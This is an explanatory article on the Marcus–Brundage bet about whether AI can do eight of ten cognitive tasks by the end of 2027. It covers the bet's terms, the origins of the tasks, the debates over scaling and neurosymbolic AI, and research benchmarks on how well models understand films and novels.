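# The Marcus–Brundage bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027

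## What Marcus and Brundage agreed

The Marcus–Brundage bet is a public wager on how capable artificial intelligence will be at the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the methods behind today's AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left the AI company OpenAI, published the terms in Marcus's online newsletter on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, all mental rather than physical. Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027; otherwise Marcus wins. Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the money goes to charity in either case.

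Several technical terms recur in the dispute. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, involves training a many-layered neural network on large amounts of data. Brundage's *Time's Up for AI Policy* describes such a network as a mass of numbers that work like knobs, which training turns a little each time the network gets something right or wrong. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer, reason and act. An agent is a language model that works in steps with tools, such as a code editor or a web browser. A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that has no basis in its sources or in reality. Marcus prefers the term "confabulation".

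Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is harder to define. It means AI with roughly the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, but definitions vary, and people often use the term without one. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same of his company's GPT-6 Astra model. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). People who disagree about AGI can argue more precisely about a list of concrete tasks.

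### Two expectations

Marcus is a professor emeritus at New York University and founded a machine-learning company that Uber later bought. He mainly criticizes the belief that developers can reach AGI by "scaling", which means training the same kind of network with ever more data and computing power. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) estimated that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into scaling, which he had long thought unlikely to succeed.

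In December 2024, Marcus argued that current techniques had left basic problems unsolved and that nobody should expect them to be solved by around the end of 2025. He does not think AGI is impossible. The day after the bet, in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he predicted with high confidence that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and added that he would not be shocked if none were reliably solved by then. He also expected hallucinations and reasoning errors to persist through the year, and agents to remain far from reliable outside very narrow uses.

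Brundage took a doctorate at Arizona State University on the human and social side of science and technology, worked briefly at the US Department of Energy and held a postdoctoral post at Oxford. He then spent six years at OpenAI, where he became head of policy research and later senior adviser on "AGI readiness", meaning how well the company and the world could cope with increasingly capable AI. In October 2024 he explained in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that he wanted to publish more freely and give others less reason to suspect him of bias. He judged that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, and he thought the term misleading because it suggests a single threshold rather than the series of levels he saw.

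In that October essay, Brundage thought it likely that in the "coming years (not decades)" AI could produce enough growth to let people retire early and live well. Two months later he was more definite, writing that AI exceeding people in nearly every cognitive domain "is almost certain to be built and deployed in ..."

OpenAI's announcement of o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 prompted the bet. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, o3 scored 75.7 per cent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 per cent with about 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024) quoted the test's creator, François Chollet, on how abrupt this gain was, since earlier OpenAI models had taken four years to rise from 0 to 5 per cent.

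Brundage published his forecast the same day. He expected developers to make further progress by scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and by combining it with agents that operate a computer. He also expected larger data centres and the gradual automation of AI research to speed up progress. He thought none of this needed a major new paradigm. Marcus drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same announcement a day later. In *o3, AGI, the art of the demo*, he called the demonstration impressive but urged readers not to take demonstrations seriously until outsiders could examine the released product.

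Brundage admitted that he had no airtight argument. One of his premises was that with enough trial and error AI can outperform people at any "well-defined task". Several of the bet's tasks fit that description fairly well, since a computer can check a proof and a lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists. But there is no such check for whether a book deserves a Pulitzer Prize. So someone could accept his premise about trial and error and still doubt that he would win.

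Marcus had been looking for an opponent for some time. Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Elon Musk over his AGI forecasts in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), and in April 2024 Marcus repeated a $1 million offer to Musk on a similar question in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*. Musk did not accept. Brundage did agree to terms, and he had a reason to want his forecast on record. He had once told people interested in AI timelines that forecasting was not necessarily the best use of their effort, but by October 2024, he explained, he had changed his mind. He had come to think that most policymakers will not act unless they see the matter as urgent, and that somebody has to show them credibly that it is.

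Marcus and Brundage discussed the terms in public before settling them. According to a reply in the comments under their post, a Manifold prediction market about the bet was based on earlier versions of that discussion, and the newsletter text is the final version.

Both men bet on what they expected rather than what they hoped for. Brundage thought rapid progress was the most likely course but was not sure it was the best one, and he wanted society to have "brakes". Marcus also worried about AI advancing quickly without matching progress in aligning it with human values.

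### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage took the tasks from two earlier lists by Marcus. They left out any that involved physical action, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware or on robotics, a field Brundage had followed less closely. They described four of the remaining tasks as things one might expect ordinary adults to do, two as work for experts, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do.

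| Task | What AI must be able to do | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watch a new mainstream film without help from reviews, follow its twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Read new mainstream novels, again without reviews, and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive, including what the text only implies | Ordinary adult |
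| 3 | Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without obvious hallucinations | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn the basics of almost any new video game in minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in its world | Ordinary adult |
| 5 | Write cogent and persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or in conversation with a non-expert, without merely joining up existing libraries | Expert |
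| 7 | Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient people |
| 8 | Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient people |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries, with little or no human involvement | Most proficient people |
| 10 | Turn arbitrary published proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose, into a symbolic form that a computer can verify | Most proficient people |

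Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks, so even if it manages all of the first six, he still needs two of the last four. In an early forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website, the 54 participants in the question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance. Yet forecasters on the same site put the chance that AI would reliably answer questions about a novel at 99 per cent, and the chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs at 90 per cent. Those two questions ran until 2030, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that forecasters' doubts were more about the deadline and the hardest tasks than about the list as a whole.

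Both men agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that AI had achieved the "general" in AGI. They did not agree that failure would show AI had not achieved it, and that claim would be hard to defend. Several readers objected that almost no human can do Tasks 7 to 9, and one of them thought those tasks were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If they are right, AI could already match most people at most mental work and Marcus could still win the bet.

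### The stakes

Marcus and Brundage also pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so charities will receive $22,000 and the result will decide only who chooses them. Without this pledge, the ten-to-one odds would make financial sense for Brundage only if he put his chance of winning above about 91 per cent.

If Brundage wins, he still gives away his $20,000, but he picks the charity and also decides where Marcus's $2,000 goes. If Marcus wins, he picks the charity that receives Brundage's $20,000. The ratio is still ten to one, but in a weaker sense, because Brundage risks only the say over $20,000 to gain the say over $2,000. Marcus and Brundage said their aim was to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money, so in practice the loser mainly suffers damage to his reputation.

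### What counts as success

Under the feasibility clause, a task counts as done if AI could do it at modest cost by the end of 2027, even if no one has tried, for instance because the task has no commercial value. As an example of modest cost, Marcus and Brundage suggested $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. The clause prevents a skeptic from winning just because nobody has built a system for a particular task, such as writing obituaries.

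The clause helps Brundage, but it also makes the outcome harder to observe, because judges may have to decide what a system would have done with a budget that nobody spent. A full trial of all ten tasks at the suggested rate would cost $10 million, more than 450 times the two donations combined, and take a hundred person-weeks. The judges will therefore probably have to rely mostly on work that companies and researchers have done for their own reasons.

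The generality clause protects Marcus by ruling out ten completely separate systems, each built for one task. An AI system may prepare for a task, as long as the cost is reasonable and the result is not a system built only for that task. The two men allowed this because people don't write great screenplays without ever having seen a film either. The clause does not settle whether two or three different systems would be acceptable, or how to treat a general language model that uses a specialized tool, such as a proof checker, for part of the job. Marcus's prediction for 2025, made the day after he signed the bet, set the stricter condition of a "single system". In the bet, the judges may decide how general the successful systems are.

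The terms are also vague about how often a system must succeed. One reader complained in the comments that this allows cherry-picking, since anybody can get a single fluke, such as one legal brief with no invented cases. The wording does allow this, because "reliably" appears in only two of the ten tasks (2 and 6), and the general terms require only that systems "can perform" a task. Two judges could therefore reach different verdicts on the same evidence if one accepted a single excellent result and the other required nine successes in ten attempts.

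### Changes after publication

Marcus and Brundage have since changed the text in several places. They added that the odds express Brundage's strong confidence and that readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. They also clarified that the biographies and obituaries in Task 3 must match the length and quality of obituaries in *The New York Times*. This makes the standard clearer but also higher, and it fits awkwardly with the label "ordinary adults", since professional journalists write those obituaries. In an early copy of their post, the introduction described Marcus as a "noted AI skeptic", but the later wording limits his skepticism to generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content.

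The largest change concerns Task 10. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, discussed his concerns about the original challenge with Ernest Davis, the computer scientist who had framed it. The resulting test is easier and more precise. It uses 20 papers and is limited to proofs that build on mathematics already available in computer-checkable libraries, or that lie within a set number of pages of it. That number was marked "TBA" and was still missing in June 2026.

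### The judges

Marcus and Brundage left all remaining questions to a panel of judges whom both must approve. The judges may consult anyone they like and take months to decide, so a verdict could come well into 2028. They can also interpret what the tasks mean. When a reader asked how AI should answer questions that a film leaves open, such as whether the killer in *No Country for Old Men* murders the hero's wife, one of the two, apparently Marcus, replied that nobody expected machines to be magic. He said he would accept an answer that it was hard to say, with considerations on each side, but noted that he was not a judge.

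It is still unclear who the judges are. As of June 2026, halfway through the three-year bet, the post named none. The choice could well matter. On 2 September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks, but that is his own assessment, and Brundage has to agree to the judges who will make the official one.

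## Where the ten tasks came from and the doubts they express

Marcus collected the ten tasks over about ten years, and the oldest began as a response to a chatbot. In June 2014 "Eugene Goostman", a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, fooled about a third of the judges in a Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. It did so mostly by changing the subject. Marcus recalled in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it said it couldn't choose right now. In an interview on WKNO FM (2014), Marcus called the Turing test "kind of a gullibility test".

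In a blog post for *The New Yorker*, Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge" instead. A program would watch any television episode or online video and answer questions about it, for instance why Walter White, the drug-making chemistry teacher in *Breaking Bad*, thought about having his partner killed. Vice's *Forget the Turing Test* reported that Marcus wanted fresh material, such as films or books "that haven't already been summarized on the web".

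Paritosh and Marcus (2016) developed the idea in *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*. Their example was a just-published spy thriller. A program that understood it could say which character leaked the secrets, why the hero flew to Moscow and whether the director of the CIA was good or evil. They also designed a game for producing a thorough set of questions. A reader who knows the story and a guesser who does not both answer each question, and a judge who also knows the story tries to tell them apart. The questions and answers all go on a shared board, so the guesser gradually catches up. Once the judge does no better than chance, the board holds roughly everything a person could learn from the story. Tasks 1 and 2 include the comprehension challenge but not the game, so the bet's judges will have to find their own way of choosing questions.

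### Two lists for Elon Musk

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus replied a day later with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, which listed five things he expected AI still to be unable to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check. He had adapted them from a text he and Ernest Davis wrote for someone working with Metaculus. Musk would win if AI managed three of the five, and in June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to manage all three. All except the cooking are now in the list of ten, as Tasks 1, 2, 6 and 10, the last two almost word for word.

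The other six tasks date from April 2024, when Musk made a bolder forecast. He told Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that AI would probably be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025, according to *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024). Marcus answered the next day with another open letter, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. By then an investor, Damion Hankejh, had raised Marcus's $1 million offer to $10 million.

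A few days later, in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus listed 14 tasks that he doubted AI would manage by the end of 2025. He described eleven as things that ordinary people do and three as things that some of the most skilled people manage "at least occasionally". Seven are physical, one is the film task with fuller wording that includes knowing when to laugh, and the other six are Tasks 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9.

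Marcus and Brundage dated their two sources to 2023 and 2024. The first date seems to be a slip, because Marcus added an update to his first letter on 7 June 2022, four days after he and Wadhwa published their larger offer. The earlier date helps answer a reader of Marcus and Brundage's post who thought the tasks "overly tainted by the LLM era", meaning chosen with large language models in mind. The complaint is fair for Tasks 3 and 5, which include conditions about hallucination, but Marcus wrote the first list about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

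Leaving out physical tasks removed the cook from the first list. The second list lost two kinds of driving, mountain biking, housecleaning, making breakfast, babysitting and looking after elderly people. There is a good case for keeping robotics out of the bet, since a robot may drop an egg because its hand works badly, which reveals little about its intelligence.

The cut also removed an area where Marcus had an advantage. In his 2022 letter he had described a general household robot as far harder to build than a self-driving car, because every home is different and has its own dangers. The cut made the list a narrower measure of general intelligence, too. Scientific American had described several replacements for the Turing test, including a construction challenge by Charles Ortiz, a researcher who considered perception and physical action important parts of intelligent behaviour.

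### Why Marcus expected deep learning to fail

Marcus's main argument in the 2022 letter is that deep learning works well only where data are plentiful, and developers have plenty of data about common situations but very little about unusual ones. A self-driving car may drive very well on a clear day in Palo Alto but struggle in snow. A few weeks before he wrote, a Tesla that someone had "summoned" drove into a parked $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. People, by contrast, can reason about what an unfamiliar object might be and how it got there. If Marcus is right, tests that consist mostly of common cases will make a system look more capable than it is.

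These doubts reflect Marcus's argument in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalizing, while symbolic systems, which are programs that apply explicit rules, are good at generalizing but do not learn. For example, the rule y = 2x holds for every number, but a network that has learned doubling only from small numbers may go wrong on large ones. Since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus has held that AI needs explicit variables and operations on them. He therefore favours hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which join a neural network to symbolic tools.

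He also argued that language models have no explicit model of the world, meaning an internal record of which people and things exist, where they are and what causes what. In January 2020 he gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, short passages to complete. One described someone who put two trophies on a table and then added another, and the model gave the total as five. Another described keys left in a pub, and the model gave their location as a little tower in England. Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (2022) reprinted these failures along with Marcus's conclusion that such systems cannot follow who did what to whom, when or why.

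Hallucination fits the same diagnosis. A model that has learned what legal citations look like, but has no record of which cases exist, can produce a convincing citation to a made-up case.

Marcus doubted that developers could repair such faults one by one. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace an error to particular lines of code. Nobody fully understands how a trained network reaches its output, so developers mostly collect more data and retrain it. Solving one problem this way often creates another. He did not want them to abandon deep learning. In a 2018 article quoted in the letter, he compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful but cannot replace hammers and wrenches. He thought AGI would require several new techniques, and that seven years might be too short to invent them and turn them into products.

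### The reply that larger models overcome these failures

Alexander, a well-known blogger, thought the failures were temporary. In 2022 he gave a newer version of OpenAI's GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. On six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he gave it four and a half points. He also tried similar prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just trained the model on Marcus's examples.

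In a second essay that month, Alexander argued more generally that if each larger model solves more problems than the last, the latest model's remaining failures do not show that progress will stop short of human level. For example, GPT-3 had about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), up from about one billion in GPT-2, and reasoned noticeably better.

Alexander also doubted that a world model is a separate part that developers must add. He suggested that human reasoning grows out of pattern-matching, which becomes more abstract as the brain develops and absorbs a culture's habits of thought. A five-year-old he tested on Marcus's questions scored 73 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-3. One child is weak evidence, and Alexander was "close to 50-50" on whether world-modelling emerges in this way.

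Marcus replied that right answers to familiar questions prove little. He and Alexander debated this point most clearly in 2025, over AI-generated images. Three years earlier, Alexander had bet a reader $100 that AI would soon master "compositionality" in images, which means arranging the right parts in the right way, such as a red sphere on a blue cube. Alexander (2025) describes the test in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. A model had to get every element right in at least three of five complex prompts. Models fell short in 2022 and again in January 2024, but OpenAI's GPT-4o passed in June 2025.

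In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but not that the model had mastered the skill. Prompts discussed publicly can end up in training data, and developers can add more examples of the same kind. So Marcus wrote a new prompt describing five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. The same model failed four times in a row. He predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, also the deadline for his bet with Brundage.

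Alexander has the better record on whether particular failures last. Most of the GPT-2 failures disappeared within two and a half years, and the image failures took three. But each man used prompts that favoured his own side. Developers were more likely to have dealt with Alexander's old prompts than with new ones, and Marcus went looking for failures until he found some. Few people ask for a five-legged dog, so a failure there is weak evidence of how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. Neither man measured how often models fail on new cases that nobody picked to make them pass or fail. The bet could come closer to measuring this, because Tasks 1 and 2 call for new but mainstream films and novels.

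### How the wording reflects these doubts

Several phrases in the bet correspond to weaknesses that Marcus had predicted.

| Phrase | Tasks | Predicted weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "previously unseen" | 1 | A model may repeat what people have written about a film instead of working out the story. |
| "almost any new" | 4 | A model that needs large amounts of data will struggle to learn an unfamiliar game in a few hours. |
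| "reliably" | 2, 6 | A model may handle common cases well and still fail on unusual ones. |
| "without hallucinating" | 5 | A model that has learned patterns of words rather than facts will invent cases that look real. |
| "arbitrary" | 10 | Developers may fix the examples they know about without giving the model a general ability. |
| "little or no human involvement" | 7, 8, 9 | People may supply the judgement and direction that the model lacks. |

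The last phrase does not appear in the April 2024 list, so Marcus and Brundage added it for the bet. It has since become important to how Marcus interprets new results. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work for months. He argued that if AGI had arrived, this guidance would have been unnecessary.

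The wording of the tasks matches Marcus's theory less closely in two places. "Arbitrary" in Task 10 no longer requires a system to go as far from familiar material as it did before Marcus and Brundage softened the task. And nothing in Marcus's theory applies specifically to writing prize-level books and screenplays. Almost everyone fails at those, including people who reason well and understand the world, so AI could also fail at them for reasons other than the weaknesses in the table.

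### The problem of hybrid systems

The bet covers "AI systems" of any design, while Marcus's theory is about what deep learning can do without symbolic help. Suppose a language model drafts a legal brief and an ordinary program then checks every citation against a database of real cases. One reader of the bet expected something like this, a "reality interrogation wrapper", to make Tasks 3 and 5 possible. The system would count towards Brundage's eight tasks, but Marcus could fairly reply that he had recommended hybrid systems all along.

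By 2026 he was already making this argument about existing products. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus (2026) described Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as "plainly neurosymbolic", though he thought its symbolic code was a mess. In a post on X that May, he called the industry's use of symbolic tools "absolute vindication" of what he had argued for 30 years. In another post, he also cited tool use, code interpreters (which run the programs that a model writes) and symbolic "harnesses" (the software that surrounds a model and manages its work). In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) still argued against the idea that "scaling is all you need" and judged hybrid systems the most promising path to robust reasoning.

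Marcus's earlier writing partly supports the claim of vindication. In 2018 and again in 2022, he called for deep learning to be supplemented with other methods. But he also said that language models lacked real comprehension, and a coding agent does little to confirm that. In such an agent, a neural network interprets the request, makes the plan and writes the program, while the symbolic tools mostly run the program and check the result. Alexander could accept all of this. In 2022 he gave a 66 per cent chance that AGI would descend from the deep learning behind GPT-3 without a paradigm shift centred on people deliberately adding neurosymbolic systems. A network that learns to use an ordinary code interpreter might fit both men's views.

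If every model with a code interpreter counts as a hybrid, nearly all of today's leading agents are hybrids, and hardly any success could count against Marcus's theory. Tasks 1 and 2 offer the best test, because a database or proof checker can't work out why a character in a new novel lied to her sister. If a language model could answer such questions reliably without symbolic tools, that would be strong evidence against Marcus's view that training alone cannot produce this kind of understanding.

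Outsiders may not be able to tell which kind of system has succeeded. When OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the unreleased model behind them might be a real step towards AGI. Alternatively, OpenAI might have made clever use of synthetic data (computer-generated training examples) and Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, with no benefit outside mathematics. He complained that the company had disclosed too little about its method for anyone to tell which explanation was right. The judges of the bet could face the same difficulty, although they need to understand a system's design only well enough to decide how general it is.

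### Whether the list is too hard to measure generality

One of the readers who objected to the prize-level tasks said that 99.99999 per cent of people cannot do them. In a Physics Forums thread from September 2026, *On Progress Toward AGI*, another commenter wrote that Marcus had set the bar "quite high for AGI".

The history of the list supports this objection. In 2022 Marcus was testing a forecast about AGI, which he defined as intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or beyond those of humans. None of the five tasks he proposed then involved a prize. He added the Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel tasks in 2024 to answer Musk's much stronger claim about AI "smarter than any one human". Marcus pointed out at the time that this claim would be refuted by a single piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. The prize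 tasks are well suited to testing Musk's claim, but they are a poor guide to whether AI has reached the ordinary human level.

A system can also achieve something very difficult without being general. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat a chess grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Alexander noted that IBM's Deep Blue, which did beat a grandmaster, could not even play checkers. A reader of the bet made a similar point about Task 9, noting that AlphaFold, a specialized system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had just brought its developers a Nobel Prize.

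Marcus and Brundage can answer that their claim was about eight tasks together, and that they never meant any one task to prove generality. The variety of the list makes that claim reasonable, because a system that could follow films, argue legal cases, learn games and write software would be hard to dismiss as narrow. Marcus had argued for variety in Scientific American, writing that no single test can measure intelligence, just as none can measure athletic ability.

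Failure is harder to interpret, partly because the tasks people find easiest are not necessarily the ones AI will master first. A system might convert proofs into symbolic form before it can tell when a film is funny. In Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording warned against treating AI systems as similar to humans, because "they are different".

The same system could even produce opposite results in the two bets. A system that managed everything except the three prize-level tasks would have done four of the five tasks on Marcus's 2022 list, one more than Musk needed to win, but Marcus would win the 2024 bet.

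## Following a new film or novel

Tasks 1 and 2 are based on the comprehension challenge that Marcus proposed in 2014. Task 1 requires an AI to answer roughly the questions about a new film that a viewer could answer just after seeing it. Task 2 requires similar answers about novels, and the answers must go beyond the literal text "in ways that would be clear to ordinary people", as Marcus and Brundage put it.

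### What a judge would have to check

The judges could check each part of the two tasks in roughly the following way.

| Part | Task | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Plot and characters | 1, 2 | Ask who did what to whom, and in what order |
| Motives and how they change | 1, 2 | Ask what the same character wanted at several points in the story |
| The twist | 1 | Ask what it was and which earlier scenes it puts in a new light |
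| When to laugh | 1 | Compare the moments the system picks with those at which a cinema audience laughed |
| Summary | 1 | Have one person who knows the film look for spoilers and inventions, and another who doesn't say whether the summary is useful |
| What the text only implies | 2 | Ask about something the author never states but most readers understand |

One reader of the bet proposed an "Agatha Christie test", in which an AI reads a new murder mystery and works out who did it and how. If the AI had to answer before the last chapter, the test would be harder than anything in Task 2, because many human readers guess wrong. The bet only requires a system to understand the solution once the author has revealed it.

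### Why the film or novel must be new

Developers train language models on much of the public web, including reviews, plot summaries and fan discussions, so a model can answer questions about a film without being shown any of it. In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models only a film's title, its year and a question with four possible answers. The models got between 38.8 and 40.7 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. They did better on subjects that critics like to discuss, such as symbolism, than on particular things on the screen.

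An AI model working from memory can also confuse one work with another. When DeepSeek-R1 had to summarize Philip K. Dick's novel *The Man in the High Castle* from memory, it described the television series of the same name instead, according to *Evaluating book summaries from internal knowledge in Large Language Models* (2025).

The simplest safeguard is to use works released after the model's training data end. *ECP-Bench* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with questions about the marketing of films, games and music. The accuracy of leading models fell by up to 19.1 percentage points on works released since the start of 2026. The questions covered details such as taglines and box-office results, so the drop shows how much models rely on memory but not how well they follow a new story.

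This safeguard leaves testers with little material, because developers keep updating their training data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists stated cutoffs as late as June 2026 for Anthropic's current models and finds none for several Chinese developers. The judges of the bet have an advantage because they may take months to assess the systems that exist at the end of 2027. They could keep a copy of a system from December 2027 and test it on films and novels released in early 2028. They would also have to switch off web search, or the system could read the reviews.

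Another way is to use unpublished work. For *Reading Subtext* (2024), writers supplied their own short stories, which were not online, and judged the models' summaries of them. Judges could test models on advance copies of novels if publishers agreed.

Bamman and colleagues chose a third method because they wanted films that other researchers could legally share. They started with 779 questions and removed 151, so that models working from memory did no better than chance on the rest. This makes old films usable, but it guards against answers from memory less reliably than using a film that did not exist when the model was trained.

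### How a model watches a film

A two-hour film at 24 frames a second contains more than 170,000 still images. Many tests give a model only a small sample of them. With 128 evenly spaced frames, the model gets one image about every 56 seconds and nothing in between.

A transcript records what people say and in what order, but omits faces, gestures, music and any action that nobody mentions. Researchers often use transcripts anyway because every language model can read them. *CineSubBench* (2026), for instance, covers 1,012 films through their subtitles alone. For a richer account, researchers can have one model describe each short clip in words, including the sound, and another answer questions from the descriptions. Some models can take in the whole film if it fits into the context window, the amount of material a model can handle at once.

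Bamman and colleagues compared these methods on 61 popular Hollywood films, all released by 1963. Seven members of the team watched the films and wrote multiple-choice questions about things such as plot, character, setting and the order of events. One question was why a man called Charles did not leave the scene right after committing a murder. The table shows how Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's lighter models, did on the 628 questions that remained after the memory check.

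| What Gemini 3 Flash received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.6% |
| 256 silent frames | 39.3% |
| A transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% |
| Written descriptions of clips about a minute long, with sound | 58.9% |
| The full film with sound | 61.1% |

The transcript helped the model more than the silent frames did, but the model scored highest when it had both. Human viewers, who could go back to the film as often as they liked, scored 82.0 per cent.

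That 21-point gap does not directly show how a model would do on Task 1. The team did not try stronger models, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the films themselves. Some of its questions are about details people don't normally notice, such as where the camera was when a character entered a room. The human viewers answered 133 questions from ten films, apparently before the memory check had removed any, so their test was not quite the same as the model's. On the other hand, a model can guess the right option in a multiple-choice test, while a judge of the bet could ask it to explain a character's motives in its own words.

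*VideoOdyssey* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did test Gemini 3.1 Pro, using 100 videos that lasted 109 minutes on average and ranged from films and television to surveillance footage. In the version of the test that depends on images, a person would have to watch for an average of 16 minutes without a break to be sure of an answer. People got 84.4 per cent of these questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, got 56.3 per cent. In a second version that required both sound and images, the scores were 80.7 and 46.1 per cent.

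The models were severely handicapped because they received only 128 frames in the first version and 64 in the second. To find out how much of the problem was locating the right moment, researchers gave several models just the stretch of video that contained the answer. On questions that needed less than half a minute of video, accuracy rose by more than 20 points. When the relevant stretch was longer than 15 minutes, the models often did no better, and sometimes did worse. They also had trouble connecting events over a long period, which is a large part of following a plot.

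Earlier work had suggested the same. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (2025) describes a test with more than 50 films and over 850 pairs of claims, one true and one false. The 22 models did much worse than people, but improved significantly when given only the scenes relevant to the claim.

He and colleagues also found that Gemini models relied heavily on speech and did poorly with music and other sounds. This could matter for Task 1, since a change in a film's music may be the audience's only warning that something is wrong.

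### How a model reads a novel

Less gets lost when a model reads a novel, because the whole text usually fits into the context window. The novels used in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) averaged 127,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the longest had 336,000. Leading models can now take in about a million tokens.

A model may be able to take in a book without being able to reason about it. A popular early test hid one odd sentence in a long text and had the model find it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did this perfectly but scored only 40.2 per cent on NoCha, a harder test designed by Karpinska and colleagues.

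NoCha uses 67 books, all but four of them published in 2023 or 2024. People who had read them wrote 1,001 pairs of nearly identical claims, one true and one false. The model receives the book and one claim at a time, and it scores only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The example on the NoCha website comes from the fantasy mystery *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a skilled character cannot work out what kind of portal a certain key opens. This is because the "key" is really the cure for a poison. A model that searched only for sentences about keys and portals could easily miss this.

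The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, got 55.8 per cent of the pairs right. Human readers got 97.4 per cent of single claims right, equivalent to roughly 95 per cent of pairs if their mistakes were independent. On average, models did better when one or two sentences were enough to determine the answer (59.8 per cent) than when it depended on the whole book (41.6 per cent). The models' explanations were often wrong even when their answers were right, so a judge of Task 2 should read the explanations too.

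By 2025 the best models handled long stories much better. The test Fiction.liveBench uses stories from a website for amateur writers. Its questions require a model to work out what characters think and what the text only implies, according to the research group Epoch AI. The technology news site The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 matched Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on texts of up to 128,000 tokens but did far worse at 192,000, while Gemini stayed stable. The test has only 36 questions, so small differences in score mean little.

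*SagaScale* (2026) tests 12 models on full-length novels, and the English ones average more than 250,000 tokens. Most of the models struggled with such long texts, with Gemini 2.5 Pro again the exception. Models could do far better when given the whole book than when given excerpts picked by a search program. But the questions came from sources such as Wikipedia pages about the novels, so the books were not new to the models. Good scores may therefore partly reflect memory.

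Changing motives are probably harder to follow than plot facts. *MultivationBench* (2026) tests whether models can follow characters' motives through stories told in words and pictures, and revise their conclusions as new evidence appears. The test was difficult for all the models. Some were good at suggesting plausible motives but less good at identifying exactly the right set. In *Reading Subtext*, models from 2024 had particular trouble with unreliable narrators, whose accounts the reader is not supposed to believe.

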